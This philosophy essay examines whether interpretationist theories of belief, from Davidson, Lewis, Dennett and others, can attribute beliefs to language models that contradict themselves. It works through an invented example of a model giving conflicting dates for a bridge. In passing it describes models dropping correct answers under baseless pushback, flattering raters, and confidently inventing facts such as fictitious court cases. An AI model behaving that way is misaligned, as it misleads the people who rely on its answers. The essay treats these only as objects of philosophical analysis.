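# Charity and rationality constraints in interpreting inconsistent language models

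## Interpreting a speaker who contradicts itself

Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. Philosophers developed the view with people in mind and now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Supposing that these models are rational is awkward because they sometimes change an answer when a user rewords the question, state invented facts with confidence, and give probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. Philosophers disagree about whether an interpreter can still treat such a system as a rational believer and, if so, which beliefs she should attribute to it.

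### Two unknowns

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) approached belief through a thought experiment adapted from his teacher, W. V. O. Quine. A linguist arrives among people whose language no outsider has studied, knowing nothing of what they believe. A rabbit runs past and one of them calls out "Gavagai!" The obvious translation, "There's a rabbit", assumes that he saw the rabbit and took it for one. If he mistook it for a young fox, the word may mean "fox". The linguist has to work out what a subject believes, wants and means from behaviour alone, a task Davidson called radical interpretation.

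Davidson assumes that the linguist can detect one attitude from the start, that of holding a sentence true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* recounts that he called this attitude a "vector of two forces" because it depends on both what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes. The linguist could infer the beliefs from the meanings, or the meanings from the beliefs, but knows neither.

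She gets around this problem by assuming that a speaker with a rabbit in front of him believes roughly what she would believe in his place. She then collects cases, such as a man holding "Gavagai!" true at noon on Saturday with a rabbit in view. With enough cases, she generalises that speakers of the language hold the sentence true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She provisionally concludes that the sentence *is* true when, and only when, the speaker can see a rabbit. This last step, from "held true" to "true", works only if the speakers are mostly right about rabbits.

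The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* then describes a long process of adjustment. The linguist tries her provisional meanings on new utterances. Some of these meanings attribute odd beliefs to the speakers, and she either accepts the oddity or revises the meanings, until beliefs and meanings reach some sort of equilibrium. More than one overall interpretation may survive, but Davidson did not think this made belief unreal. He compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without conflicting.

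### The principle of charity

In making this assumption, the linguist applies the principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to take the speaker to be mostly consistent and mostly right. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Davidson first stated the principle as a single demand, that the speaker's beliefs be mostly true, and later divided it in two.

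The coherence constraint requires an interpreter to assume that a speaker's beliefs fit together more or less logically. Without this assumption, she could not even identify the speaker's word for "and". Suppose the speaker accepts a compound sentence joined by "blip" exactly when he accepts both of its parts. This suggests that "blip" means "and" only if the interpreter assumes that he does not generally accept conjunctions while rejecting their parts.

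The truth constraint, which Davidson called "correspondence", concerns whether the speaker's beliefs are true in the interpreter's judgment. It applies most strongly to things in plain view, like the rabbit, which affect both speaker and interpreter directly. There is more room for reasonable error about things that are harder to observe. If the linguist learns that the villagers grew up on stories in which rabbits carry messages from the dead, she should attribute that belief to them even though she thinks it is false, because doing so makes better sense of them than assuming they agree with her.

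Charity in this sense has little to do with kindness, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the name somewhat misleading. For Davidson, someone must meet the norms of rationality to have thoughts at all, so an interpreter who cannot find enough consistency in someone's behaviour has nothing to interpret. She may withdraw any particular belief she has attributed, but not charity itself, since every attribution presupposes it. This is a strong claim, and some philosophers defend weaker versions.

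### What counts as a good explanation

Radical interpretation seems to be a method for finding out what someone believes, and interpretationists add that there are no facts about belief beyond those it could find. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), trace this view to Davidson and to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and they set out three tests of whether a hypothesis about beliefs and desires explains behaviour well. Its predictions must be accurate enough. It must have power, meaning that it yields predictions in many independently specifiable circumstances, and those predictions must be easy to derive. A hypothesis must do well enough on the three tests together, and the threshold may depend on what other explanations are available.

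Their examples are a falling apple and a customer who wants coffee. One can easily explain the apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground, but nobody can tell when the apple has this desire except by watching it fall. From the customer's desire for coffee, however, one can predict that she will buy a cup if she believes that buying one is the best way to get it, that she will stop after several, and that she may want another tomorrow. Physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it in practice to predict a trip to the café. The coffee example also shows why rationality belongs in the definition, because one cannot predict what a person will do from her desires and beliefs unless she acts on her beliefs to get what she wants.

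Beliefs can explain a speaker's behaviour well without explaining all of it. People shiver, misspeak and remember things that never happened, and biology explains these episodes better than belief does. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model's failures may likewise be exceptions in behaviour that belief explains well overall. They also stress that interpretationism doesn't require a believer to be conscious or intelligent, or to have a particular part that corresponds to each belief.

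Unlike the linguist's villagers, a chatbot writes in languages its users already know. An interpreter will therefore be inclined to take the meanings of its sentences as given and work out its beliefs from them, the reverse of the linguist's procedure. That seems mostly sound. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's sentences can inherit meaning from the human writing on which developers trained it, much as a photocopied page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare. On that account, though, most of the sentences would be meaningful even if the model believed nothing, so meaningful output is weak evidence that the model has beliefs. Taking the meanings as given also removes one way of resolving contradictions. The linguist can often decide that she mistranslated a word, but someone who gets both "yes" and "no" to the same plain English question can seldom do that.

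### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a model given the text "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be" as the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer text. It can produce a whole essay by repeating these steps.

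Training sets the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over text, often trillions of words, and adjust the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. The resulting pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. Pretraining raises the probability of whatever people wrote, true or not. If some websites say that a bridge opened in 1898 and others say 1904, the network can learn both continuations, and a question phrased like a tourist leaflet may produce a different date from one phrased like an engineering exam.

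Post-training then prepares the model for conversation. Developers train it on sample prompts with good replies, then adjust it towards the replies that human raters ranked highest, to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Those aims can conflict. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, training will strengthen agreement along with accuracy, and if they mark down "I don't know", the model will learn to guess a date instead. The most advanced models also learn to write a chain of thought, or working notes, before the reply. The network computes its answer from text that includes these notes, so two runs with different notes can reach different answers. An interpreter cannot assume that the notes record the model's reasons, because Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the notes can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

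Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed and are the same in every conversation. The context window varies. It is the text that the network takes in when it computes the next token, and it holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents that the user or the software has added. A model together with the text of one conversation is an *instance*. Two instances of a model have the same weights but may share hardly any text. Unless the software carries something across, an answer in one has no effect on the other, so nothing keeps the model consistent with what it wrote to somebody else. Earlier text can also change the answers within a conversation. For example, ten messages about Victorian engineering may raise the probability of a Victorian date.

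A model can also contradict itself by chance, because the software usually draws the next token at random, in line with the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance matters. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 and "no" 0.25. At T = 1 the user gets "no" one time in four. At T = 0.5 the software squares both numbers and rescales, which reduces "no" to 0.1, and as T approaches zero, so does the probability of "no". The question and the weights stay the same throughout. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a model's credence, its strength of belief in a proposition as a number from 0 to 1, from the share of "yes" answers. Millière and Buckner report this objection from Keeling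 and Street, who point out that the user controls the temperature and the sampling method.

Researchers also look for beliefs inside the network using probes, small classifiers that learn to detect some property, such as the truth of a statement, from the network's internal activity. The results so far give reason for caution. In tests by Levinstein and Herrmann, described by Millière and Buckner, probes that had learned to sort true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They had apparently learned to detect something that tends to accompany truth in the training examples. For an interpretationist, even a good probe would be only supporting evidence, because on that view a system's pattern of behaviour determines what it believes.

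### Kinds of failure

"Inconsistency" covers several different things, and hallucination, which often gets the same label, need not involve inconsistency at all.

| Kind of failure | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Prompt sensitivity: the answer changes with the wording or setting of a question, though the meaning does not | "Is this mushroom edible?" gets a yes, and "Can people safely eat this mushroom?" gets a no. |
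| Logical contradiction | One reply states that every member voted in favour and that the treasurer, a member, voted against. |
| Probabilities that do not add up | A model puts a candidate's chance of winning at 70% and her chance of not winning at 45%. |
| Mismatch between what is said and what is done | A model describes a piece of software as unsafe and then builds a program on it. |
| Yielding to pressure | A model gives the right date and drops it when the user replies, with no reason, "That's wrong." |
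| Hallucination: a fluent, confident statement that is false or invented | A model cites a court case, with judge and year, that never took place. |

Not every inconsistency is irrational. A person who changes their answer about a date because a well-informed friend objects is behaving sensibly, so yielding counts against a model mainly when the objection carries no information, or when the model would have given up the opposite answer just as readily. Two wordings of a question that look equivalent may also suggest that the questioner wants to know different things.

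Hallucination makes the truth constraint harder to satisfy, but a model that hallucinates can still give coherent answers. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. An interpreter who attributes that belief to the model can still use it to make predictions, such as that the model will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's further answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the attribution would be useless for prediction and the interpreter should drop it. If its answers were that inconsistent on every subject, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs. The standard is a matter of degree, so much depends on how common and how deep the inconsistency in current models turns out to be.

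### The bridge

Suppose someone asks a model whether a certain bridge opened before 1900, using twelve different wordings, each in a new conversation. The model answers yes nine times and no three times. In another conversation, she asks for a short history of the bridge, and the model writes a paragraph that dates the opening to 1904. The example doesn't specify when the bridge actually opened.

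A simple count favours "before 1900", but the paragraph points the other way and arguably deserves more weight than a single "no", because it commits the model to a particular year. She also can't tell from the twelve answers why they split. If she repeated each wording a hundred times and three of the wordings produced "no" almost every time, the wording would be responsible. If every wording produced "no" about a quarter of the time, chance in the sampling would be the more likely cause.

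An interpreter could say that the model is one believer, that it believes the bridge opened before 1900, and that the three noes and the paragraph are noise, like slips of the tongue. She could instead say that there are many believers with different views of the bridge, one for each conversation or one for each persona (a character with a recognisable outlook that a model presents across one or many conversations). A third option is that there is one believer whose beliefs are divided into fragments, each of which guides behaviour only in some circumstances. One fragment would then govern most of the yes-or-no answers and another the writing of histories. More cautiously, she could say that the model has beliefs where its answers are consistent, but none about whether this bridge opened before 1900. Finally, she could say that it has no beliefs about anything, and that its training, the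 text in its context window and the random draw explain all thirteen replies.

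## How much rationality interpretation requires

An interpreter who asks whether the model believes that the bridge opened before 1900 already presumes that it is rational to some degree. The model's three "no" answers and its paragraph with the date 1904 are a serious problem for attributing that belief if she presumes a great deal of rationality, but perhaps not if she presumes only a little. Davidson, Dennett and David Lewis all argued that nobody can attribute beliefs without presuming quite a lot. Their reasons differ in ways that start to matter when the subject is not a person.

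### Davidson on error and its background

Davidson's *Thought and Talk* (1975) opens with someone saying "The candle is out". To utter this as an English sentence, she must intend her words to be true if and only if a certain candle is out, and she must believe that they are true under exactly that condition. So even a short remark requires several beliefs. Davidson then argues that each belief requires many others. Someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded must have beliefs such as that a gun is a weapon and that it is a physical object that lasts for a while. She need not hold any particular one of these beliefs, but if she held none of them, her thought would not be about a gun.

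The argument for the truth constraint starts from how beliefs get their subject. A belief is about guns because of its place among other beliefs about guns. Each time an interpreter attributes another error about guns to a speaker, she takes away one of the beliefs that made guns the subject. If she attributes enough errors, she has no reason left to say that his beliefs concern guns at all, and so no reason to say that he is wrong about them. An interpreter can therefore make sense of error only against a background of mostly true beliefs.

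Davidson took this argument far enough to doubt whether some ancient people really believed that the earth was flat, since they didn't know that it was a large, cool body circling a hot star. The argument looks weak here, because the ancients walked on the earth and dug in it, and it seems odd to deny that their beliefs were about it.

Davidson's later essay "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991) gives a better account of such cases, because it also ties the content of beliefs to their causes. When a child says "table", the causes of her word include the table, the light reaching her eyes and the activity in her nerves. Davidson argued that her belief is about the table because that is the cause her response shares with the responses of the people around her. If the usual causes of simple beliefs settle what those beliefs are about, simple beliefs cannot usually be false. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's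 Epistemology*, describes the consequence that the content of someone's mind entails something about the world outside it.

The coherence constraint has a similar basis. Someone who believes that a bridge is old will normally infer that it was not built last week. If he believed that it was old and also that it was built last week, and saw nothing to correct, it would be hard to say what he meant by "old". In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson has the interpreter fit her own logic onto the speaker's language "in one fell swoop", like a grid (quoted in O'Brien 2006, *Gullible Yet Intelligible*). She can then find occasional contradictions in the speaker's beliefs, since the rest of the pattern lets her identify which beliefs conflict.

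Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives an everyday example. Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails by, and the interpreter's companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. The interpreter can weigh these explanations only because she takes for granted that he sees a boat, sees its masts and is talking about it. Davidson concluded that charity "is not an option", meaning that interpreters cannot do without it, though it leaves room for what he called explicable error.

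### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gives his interpreter more information than Davidson's linguist has. She knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including his whole history and how he would have moved in other circumstances. From these facts she has to work out what Karl believes and desires, and what his sentences mean. Lewis used this exercise, which no one could carry out in practice, to ask how the physical facts about Karl settle the facts about his mind. His answer was six constraints on any acceptable interpretation.

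| Constraint | What an interpretation of Karl must do |
|---|---|
| Charity | Attribute to him the beliefs and desires he ought to have, in the interpreter's opinion |
| Rationalization | Attribute beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Fit his attitudes to a shared practice of speaking truly, so that, for example, he wants not to shout his word for "lion" unless a lion is there, and expects the same of others |
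| Generativity | Derive the meanings of his sentences from finite and fairly simple rules |
| Manifestation | Make what he is disposed to say match what he believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy |
| Triangle | Give him the same beliefs and desires whether his language or the interpreter's expresses them |

Lewis hoped to state Rationalization in terms of decision theory. What Karl does at a given moment should have the highest expected utility of all the things he could do. An action's expected utility is the average value to him of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. This calculation makes sense only if Karl's beliefs and desires are coherent enough.

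Lewis also revised Charity. He thought it more charitable to allow for Karl's life history than to give him the interpreter's own beliefs wherever the other constraints allowed it. If every map Karl has seen puts a village on the wrong side of a river, the interpreter should attribute that mistake to him rather than a truth he had no reason to accept. Lewis required that a single method of learning from evidence produce roughly the interpreter's beliefs from her evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. The match need only be rough because upbringing affects the method too, and Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalization.

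Lewis bases these constraints on common sense. He thinks everyone shares a loose theory of how beliefs, desires and meanings relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. This theory defines the word "belief" much as a theory in physics defines the terms it introduces, so a set of states counts as Karl's beliefs and desires if and only if it more or less conforms to the theory. Lewis accepts that sometimes nothing conforms perfectly. For example, a compulsive thief may have such confused desires that several imperfect interpretations fit him about equally well, and then there is no fact about which is right.

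Lewis preferred to work out a person's beliefs from all their behaviour, treating speech as just one kind, before working out what their words mean. He thought Davidson's procedure relied too much on language. Lewis's approach is hard to apply to a chatbot that only converses, because it has little behaviour apart from its sentences. A model that runs programs and edits files gives an interpreter more evidence.

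### Dennett on what a system ought to believe

Dennett's "True Believers" (1981) describes the intentional stance as a procedure. The interpreter first decides to treat a system as rational. She then works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purposes. Finally, she predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict its next move by looking for the best move on the board, without knowing anything about its program.

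A system ought to believe, roughly, the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. False beliefs need a special history, such as a lie or a trick of the light, and Dennett argued that this history will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks his train leaves at noon may have read this in a real but outdated timetable.

The other way to predict the computer is to take the design stance, which relies on how someone built the system to work, as people do with alarm clocks. This requires knowing the design, but it still works when the system does something silly.

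Dennett attributed beliefs much more widely than Davidson did. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have beliefs, while Dennett counted as a believer any system whose behavior can be predicted reliably and in enough detail from the intentional stance. Dennett expected the stance to work on people because evolution tends to remove creatures with mostly false beliefs. Language models have no such history, so whether their training produces something that believes what it ought to is an open question for each model and each subject.

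### One behaviour, three sets of goals

Would so much presumption be necessary if the interpreter simply had more evidence? A theorem about goals suggests that it would. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, but not how rational he is. A reward function, R, represents his goals by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, turns those goals into behaviour, and it contains all of his rationality along with all of his biases. The observer knows his behaviour, π, and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

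p(R) = π

Take a customer who can have coffee or tea each morning and always has coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent: picks coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Coffee |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such a trio exists for any behaviour. They also prove that any reward function can produce any behaviour, given some planner. More observation cannot help, because the observer already knows everything the customer would do.

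Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they show that all three explanations come close to the shortest possible. The anti-rational customer, for instance, differs from the rational one by only a pair of minus signs. The proof assumes a programming language in which steps like reversing a sign take little code.

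A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is probably not the simplest explanation of their behavior, because it would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number, like the last digits of a social security number, changes what they will pay for wine or for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally but do not prove it. If they are right, an observer who picks the simplest explanation may well pick a wrong one. Yet people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation. Charity is one such assumption.

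The theorem does not treat beliefs separately, since false beliefs are just one of the things that can be wrong with a planner. But similar cases are easy to construct for speakers who answer yes-or-no questions. Three speakers could give exactly the same answers even if one is sincere and believes them, another is contrary and believes the opposite, and the third is empty, giving answers that do not depend on beliefs at all.

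The contrary speaker is easier to rule out than the anti-rational customer. Reversing the sign of every number in a reward function gives another usable reward function, but reversing every belief in a consistent set often produces a contradiction. Suppose a speaker says yes to "It is raining", no to "It is cold" and yes to "It is raining or it is cold". The contrary speaker would have to believe that it is not raining, that it is cold, and that it is neither, so the coherence constraint excludes him. Davidson's linguist could make his beliefs consistent by translating "or" as "and", since he would then believe only that it is not both raining and cold. Someone who takes the meanings of a chatbot's English as given cannot do this.

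Consistency alone cannot rule out the empty-speaker hypothesis, that a chatbot has no beliefs. An interpretationist would object that this hypothesis predicts too little. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows all the behaviour, so has nothing to predict, but a real interpreter who has seen a dozen answers wants to predict the thirteenth. If attributing beliefs to the chatbot helps her do so and denying them does not, she has a reason to attribute them. That reason would be weaker if a rival theory of how the model works predicted the answer just as well.

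### Weaker presumptions

Even if an interpreter must assume some rationality, the assumption need not be as strong as Davidson's. Richard Grandy offered a replacement in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973). In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man he can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it and is not a philosopher. In the garden, out of Paul's sight, a philosopher is drinking a martini. An interpreter who wanted to make as many of Paul's beliefs true as possible would take him to mean the man in the garden, which is plainly wrong.

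Under Grandy's principle of humanity, the interpreter should relate Paul's beliefs and desires to each other and to the world in a pattern as similar as possible to her own. In his place she would have taken the water for a martini, so she attributes that mistake to him. The principle allows any amount of error that she can understand in this way. Lewis's revised version of Charity comes close to it, and Davidson moves partway toward it by allowing for explicable error, so the disagreement between charity and humanity is smaller than it first appears.

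Christopher Cherniak attacked the coherence constraint in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), mainly by arguing that checking beliefs for consistency would take too long. One way to check whether a set of sentences is consistent is to write out a truth table, which needs 2ⁿ rows for n independent sentences. For 138 sentences, that is about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows. Cherniak calculated that a computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton could not finish within twenty billion years. People have far more than 138 beliefs. Faster methods exist, but no known method is fast in every case. A theory that required believers to be fully consistent would therefore imply that no human believes anything.

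Cherniak still thought that rationality was a condition of having beliefs. A believer must make some, though not necessarily all, of the inferences that are sound and appropriate to its purposes, and must sometimes remove an inconsistency. This standard is low enough for people to meet, but it is vague about how many inferences are enough and which ones matter most. A chatbot that gives conflicting dates for a bridge in separate conversations could easily meet it. A chatbot that kept asserting both dates after a user had put them side by side would be less likely to, at least if it did this on every subject.

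O'Brien goes further, with an imaginary city called Gullible whose moral code leads its people to believe whatever anyone tells them, which mischievous tourists exploit. The Gulliblians have worked out that the world is round, and now they also believe it is flat. They say they expect no rain but take their raincoats. They argue passionately that meat is murder and then eat steak tartare with the visitors. Their beliefs are full of such contradictions, but O'Brien argues that they are still perfectly intelligible, because anyone who knows about their morals and the tourists can see how they came to believe each thing.

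Each Gulliblian in O'Brien's example has two conflicting beliefs and is aware of at most one of them at a time, and O'Brien does not suppose that any Gulliblian ever believes a proposition of the form "p and not-p". The example shows that a good explanation of where beliefs came from can make up for a lot of inconsistency. It less clearly refutes Davidson, because an interpreter identifies the Gulliblians' beliefs about raincoats and steak with the help of many ordinary beliefs about rain and food that the tourists have not changed. O'Brien concedes that interpretation might fail if conflicting beliefs left the citizens too undecided to act. Davidson and Lewis were both willing to explain some contradictions by supposing that a mind is divided.

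Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, a philosopher and a psychologist, treated charity as a default that evidence can overturn. Their "Rationality and Charity" (1983) ranks versions of the principle by strength, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never concluding that they are. They defended a moderate version, in which an interpreter should not judge someone irrational without an empirically supported account of what that person is doing instead. Under a stronger rule, a psychologist whose experiment seemed to show bad reasoning would always have to conclude that the subjects had understood the question differently, so she could never discover a mistake that teaching might correct.

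### Stich's objection and Dennett's reply

By then, psychologists had found many such mistakes. In Peter Wason's selection task, a subject sees four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The subject must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Usually fewer than one person in ten gets this right, and many choose E and 4.

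Stephen Stich used findings of this sort against Dennett in "Dennett on Intentional Systems" (1981). If only rational systems have beliefs, and people reason badly in predictable ways, then people often lack beliefs in situations where everyone attributes beliefs to them, such as the belief that the 4 was worth turning over. Stich concluded that people do not assume ideal rationality when they ordinarily talk about beliefs. He suggested that to say someone believes something is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to assert it sincerely.

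Dennett replied in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981), where he discusses Stich's example of a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass. A customer pays with a quarter, and the boy gives back 11 cents instead of 13. He may believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, or that the price was 14 cents, but he might well reject all three if the customer asked him. Dennett holds that no exact belief underlies the error. On his view, where rationality fails, we can no longer explain behavior by citing beliefs and must use the design stance, which here means describing how the boy's arithmetic went wrong.

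This seems right about the boy. He made a slip, but the rest of his thinking still makes sense. He believed he owed some change, and he would be embarrassed to learn that he had given too little. The reply works less well for the selection task, where intelligent people stick to their answer and defend it. If we said they had no belief about which cards to turn, we couldn't explain why they defend their answer.

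Dennett and Stich would therefore treat some of the bridge answers differently. Suppose three wordings nearly always produce a "no", and the model, when asked, gives reasons that fit its other answers in the same conversation. Stich could call the "no" a belief that conflicts with others. Dennett could say that the intentional stance fails for those wordings and that the model's training explains the answers. If the model reverses its answer when someone points out the conflict, and gives no reasons, the lemonade boy is the better comparison.

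### Part of what belief is, or a way of finding it

This leaves open what kind of principle charity is. On the constitutive reading, being largely rational is part of what it is to have beliefs. On the methodological reading, an interpreter assumes that her subject is rational because this helps her discover beliefs the subject already has, which may turn out to be incoherent.

Davidson, Lewis, Dennett and Cherniak all hold constitutive views, although Cherniak requires far less rationality than Davidson does. Thagard and Nisbett's default is methodological. Henderson's view in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality* (1987) is also methodological. It treats charity as preparatory, something a translator needs to construct a first rough translation. Henderson was concerned that the usual formulations of charity seem to rule out attributions of irrationality that social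 scientists make with good reason.

Davidson's argument for the constitutive reading has a gap. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he infers what the correct attribution of beliefs requires from the constraints on a successful interpreter. But the conditions for finding something often differ from the conditions for its existence. A birdwatcher with poor hearing may have to assume that nightingales sit in the open, even though others exist deep in the hedge. An interpretationist can close the gap by insisting that there are no facts about belief beyond what an ideal interpreter could find, but this is what a critic doubts. Davidson's argument about guns does not depend on an interpreter in the same way, because it concerns how beliefs get their content. Lewis also avoids the problem, because his constraints come from what the word "belief" means and his all-knowing interpreter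 is only a dramatic device.

Suppose a model is incoherent on almost every subject. On the constitutive reading, it has no beliefs, whatever anyone finds inside the network. On the methodological reading, it might have beliefs that conflict badly, but the interpreter has lost her usual way of discovering them. She could try another method, such as probing the network's internal activity, but she would still need a reason to call what the probe detected a belief.

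### The comparison class

The principle of humanity appeals to interpreters of chatbots because it permits any number of errors as long as they are explicable. But an interpreter decides which errors are explicable by drawing on her own experience. In Grandy's party example, she has eyes much like Paul's, she has mistaken one drink for another herself, and she knows what she would have thought in the same doorway. She has no such experience to draw on with a language model, because she has never read trillions of words without seeing anything they describe, or answered a question with no memory of having answered it an hour before.

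She might use human beings as the standard anyway. By that standard, some of a model's errors look familiar. If most of the websites in its training text gave the wrong date for the bridge, a human reader of those websites would probably have got it wrong too. Changing the date because the question sounds like a tourist leaflet is much stranger. She might instead compare the model with other language models, among which that sort of change is more common, but then almost nothing may count as inexplicable. Every output of a network has a cause, and O'Brien distinguishes explaining behaviour by its causes from making it intelligible by giving reasons for it. The principle of humanity requires reasons. The fact that language models often respond to phrasing may be a good causal explanation of the "no", but it is not a reason to think that the bridge opened after 1900.

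Lewis's revised version of Charity runs into the same difficulty. It requires a single method of learning that would lead the interpreter from her evidence to her beliefs and the model from its evidence to its beliefs. It isn't obvious whether the model's evidence is the whole training text, only what is in the context window, or both. There is also little reason to expect a shared method. Lewis drew his constraints from a common-sense theory of persons, which covers roughly how a sheltered childhood affects someone's judgment but doesn't cover post-training.

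In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) made the comparison class part of his theory, having decided that he was wrong to interpret Karl in isolation. On his revised view, the best interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that works best for Karl's kind, even if it does badly in Karl's own case. Lewis compared Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator of a type in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number. If one calculator is made defective, so that the state lacks its normal effects, Lewis says the state still counts as storing the number, because that is what it does in calculators of that type. Such cases have to be exceptional, since if most calculators of a type behaved this way, the type would have a different best interpretation.

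For a person, the relevant kind is usually humanity. A language model belongs to several kinds at once: everything that runs on the same weights, all the models from one developer, chatbots in general, or perhaps everything that uses human language. Suppose the kind is everything that runs on the same weights, and most conversations with those instances support a belief that the bridge opened before 1900. Then an instance that answers "no" may have that belief too, like the defective calculator. If each conversation is its own kind, the "no" has to be interpreted without evidence from other conversations.

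Lewis expected that in some hard cases nothing would settle the choice of kind, and he thought the subject's attitudes would then be partly indeterminate. He offered two ways to describe such a subject. The first attributes only the beliefs that all the eligible schemes assign, so the model would have no belief about whether the bridge opened before 1900. The second, which he called more daring, attributes every belief that any eligible scheme assigns, so the model would believe both that the bridge opened before 1900 and that it did not.

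## One believer with noisy answers

The simplest way to keep charity in the bridge example is to treat every answer as an imperfect reading of a single set of beliefs, rather than as the expression of a separate belief. Similarly, if someone steps on a bathroom scale four times and reads 70.1, 69.8, 70.4 and 70.0 kilograms, she treats the readings as imperfect measurements of one weight. The coherence constraint then applies to the beliefs behind the answers, which may fit together well even when the answers conflict.

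The problem with this view is that any answer can be called noise. An interpreter could choose any belief and dismiss every answer that conflicts with it, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could pair any goals with any behaviour. So the view needs an account of how much noise a believer can produce, and a test that it could fail.

### Predicting well enough

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's "What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide" (2025) defines interpretationism in a way that allows for noise. The definition, as quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), requires only that the hypothesis that the system is a rational believer predict its actions "sufficiently well", so the hypothesis can get some actions wrong.

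In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein compared beliefs to tectonic plates. Plates exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology, which they are if and only if they help to explain the geological data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so beliefs exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of behaviour. He and Lederman call this view objective interpretationism because it treats beliefs as no less real than plates, and not just as a convenient way of talking. The comparison suits the noise view, since geologists do not conclude that a plate doesn't exist when an earthquake happens in the middle of it.

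Goldstein and Lederman assign beliefs to each conversation separately rather than treating the whole model as one believer, but anyone who does treat it that way can use their standard.

Defenders also point out that people give noisy answers. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue on a statistics blog, Jessica imagines a speaker whose audience won't let her say that language models have beliefs and objects to each weaker term she tries. Jessica points to a large body of research showing that the beliefs people report depend on how researchers ask for them. People's probabilities often break the rules of probability, and their reported beliefs do not always explain their decisions. Smolin and Wilder make a similar point about the step from a fuzzy belief to an exact number or a definite choice.

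One reader commented on the dialogue that "belief" implies a sort of consciousness that computers lack, and that using the word encourages people to think of a chatbot as a person. Interpretationists reject the first claim because they don't think belief requires consciousness. The second claim may well be true, but it's a reason to be careful with the word in public, not a reason to think the attribution is false.

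The comparison with people shows only that some noise is compatible with having beliefs. A language model's noise may still differ from a person's in amount or kind.

### Cappelen and Dever on error

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a bolder claim, that ChatGPT has a mind much like a human one, with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions. They then apply inferences people routinely make about one another, treating correct answers as evidence of knowledge, actions as evidence of goals, and arguments as evidence of reasoning. They argue that anyone who grants that ChatGPT answers questions should therefore accept that it has such a mind.

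They offer this as an argument from evidence, and they stay neutral on Davidson's claim that being mostly right is part of what it is to have beliefs. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility of an innocent explanation doesn't weaken that conclusion. In the same way, they say, it doesn't matter that philosophers can imagine a mindless system that behaves just like a person. But evidence can be outweighed, and the contradictions in a model's answers look like they might outweigh it.

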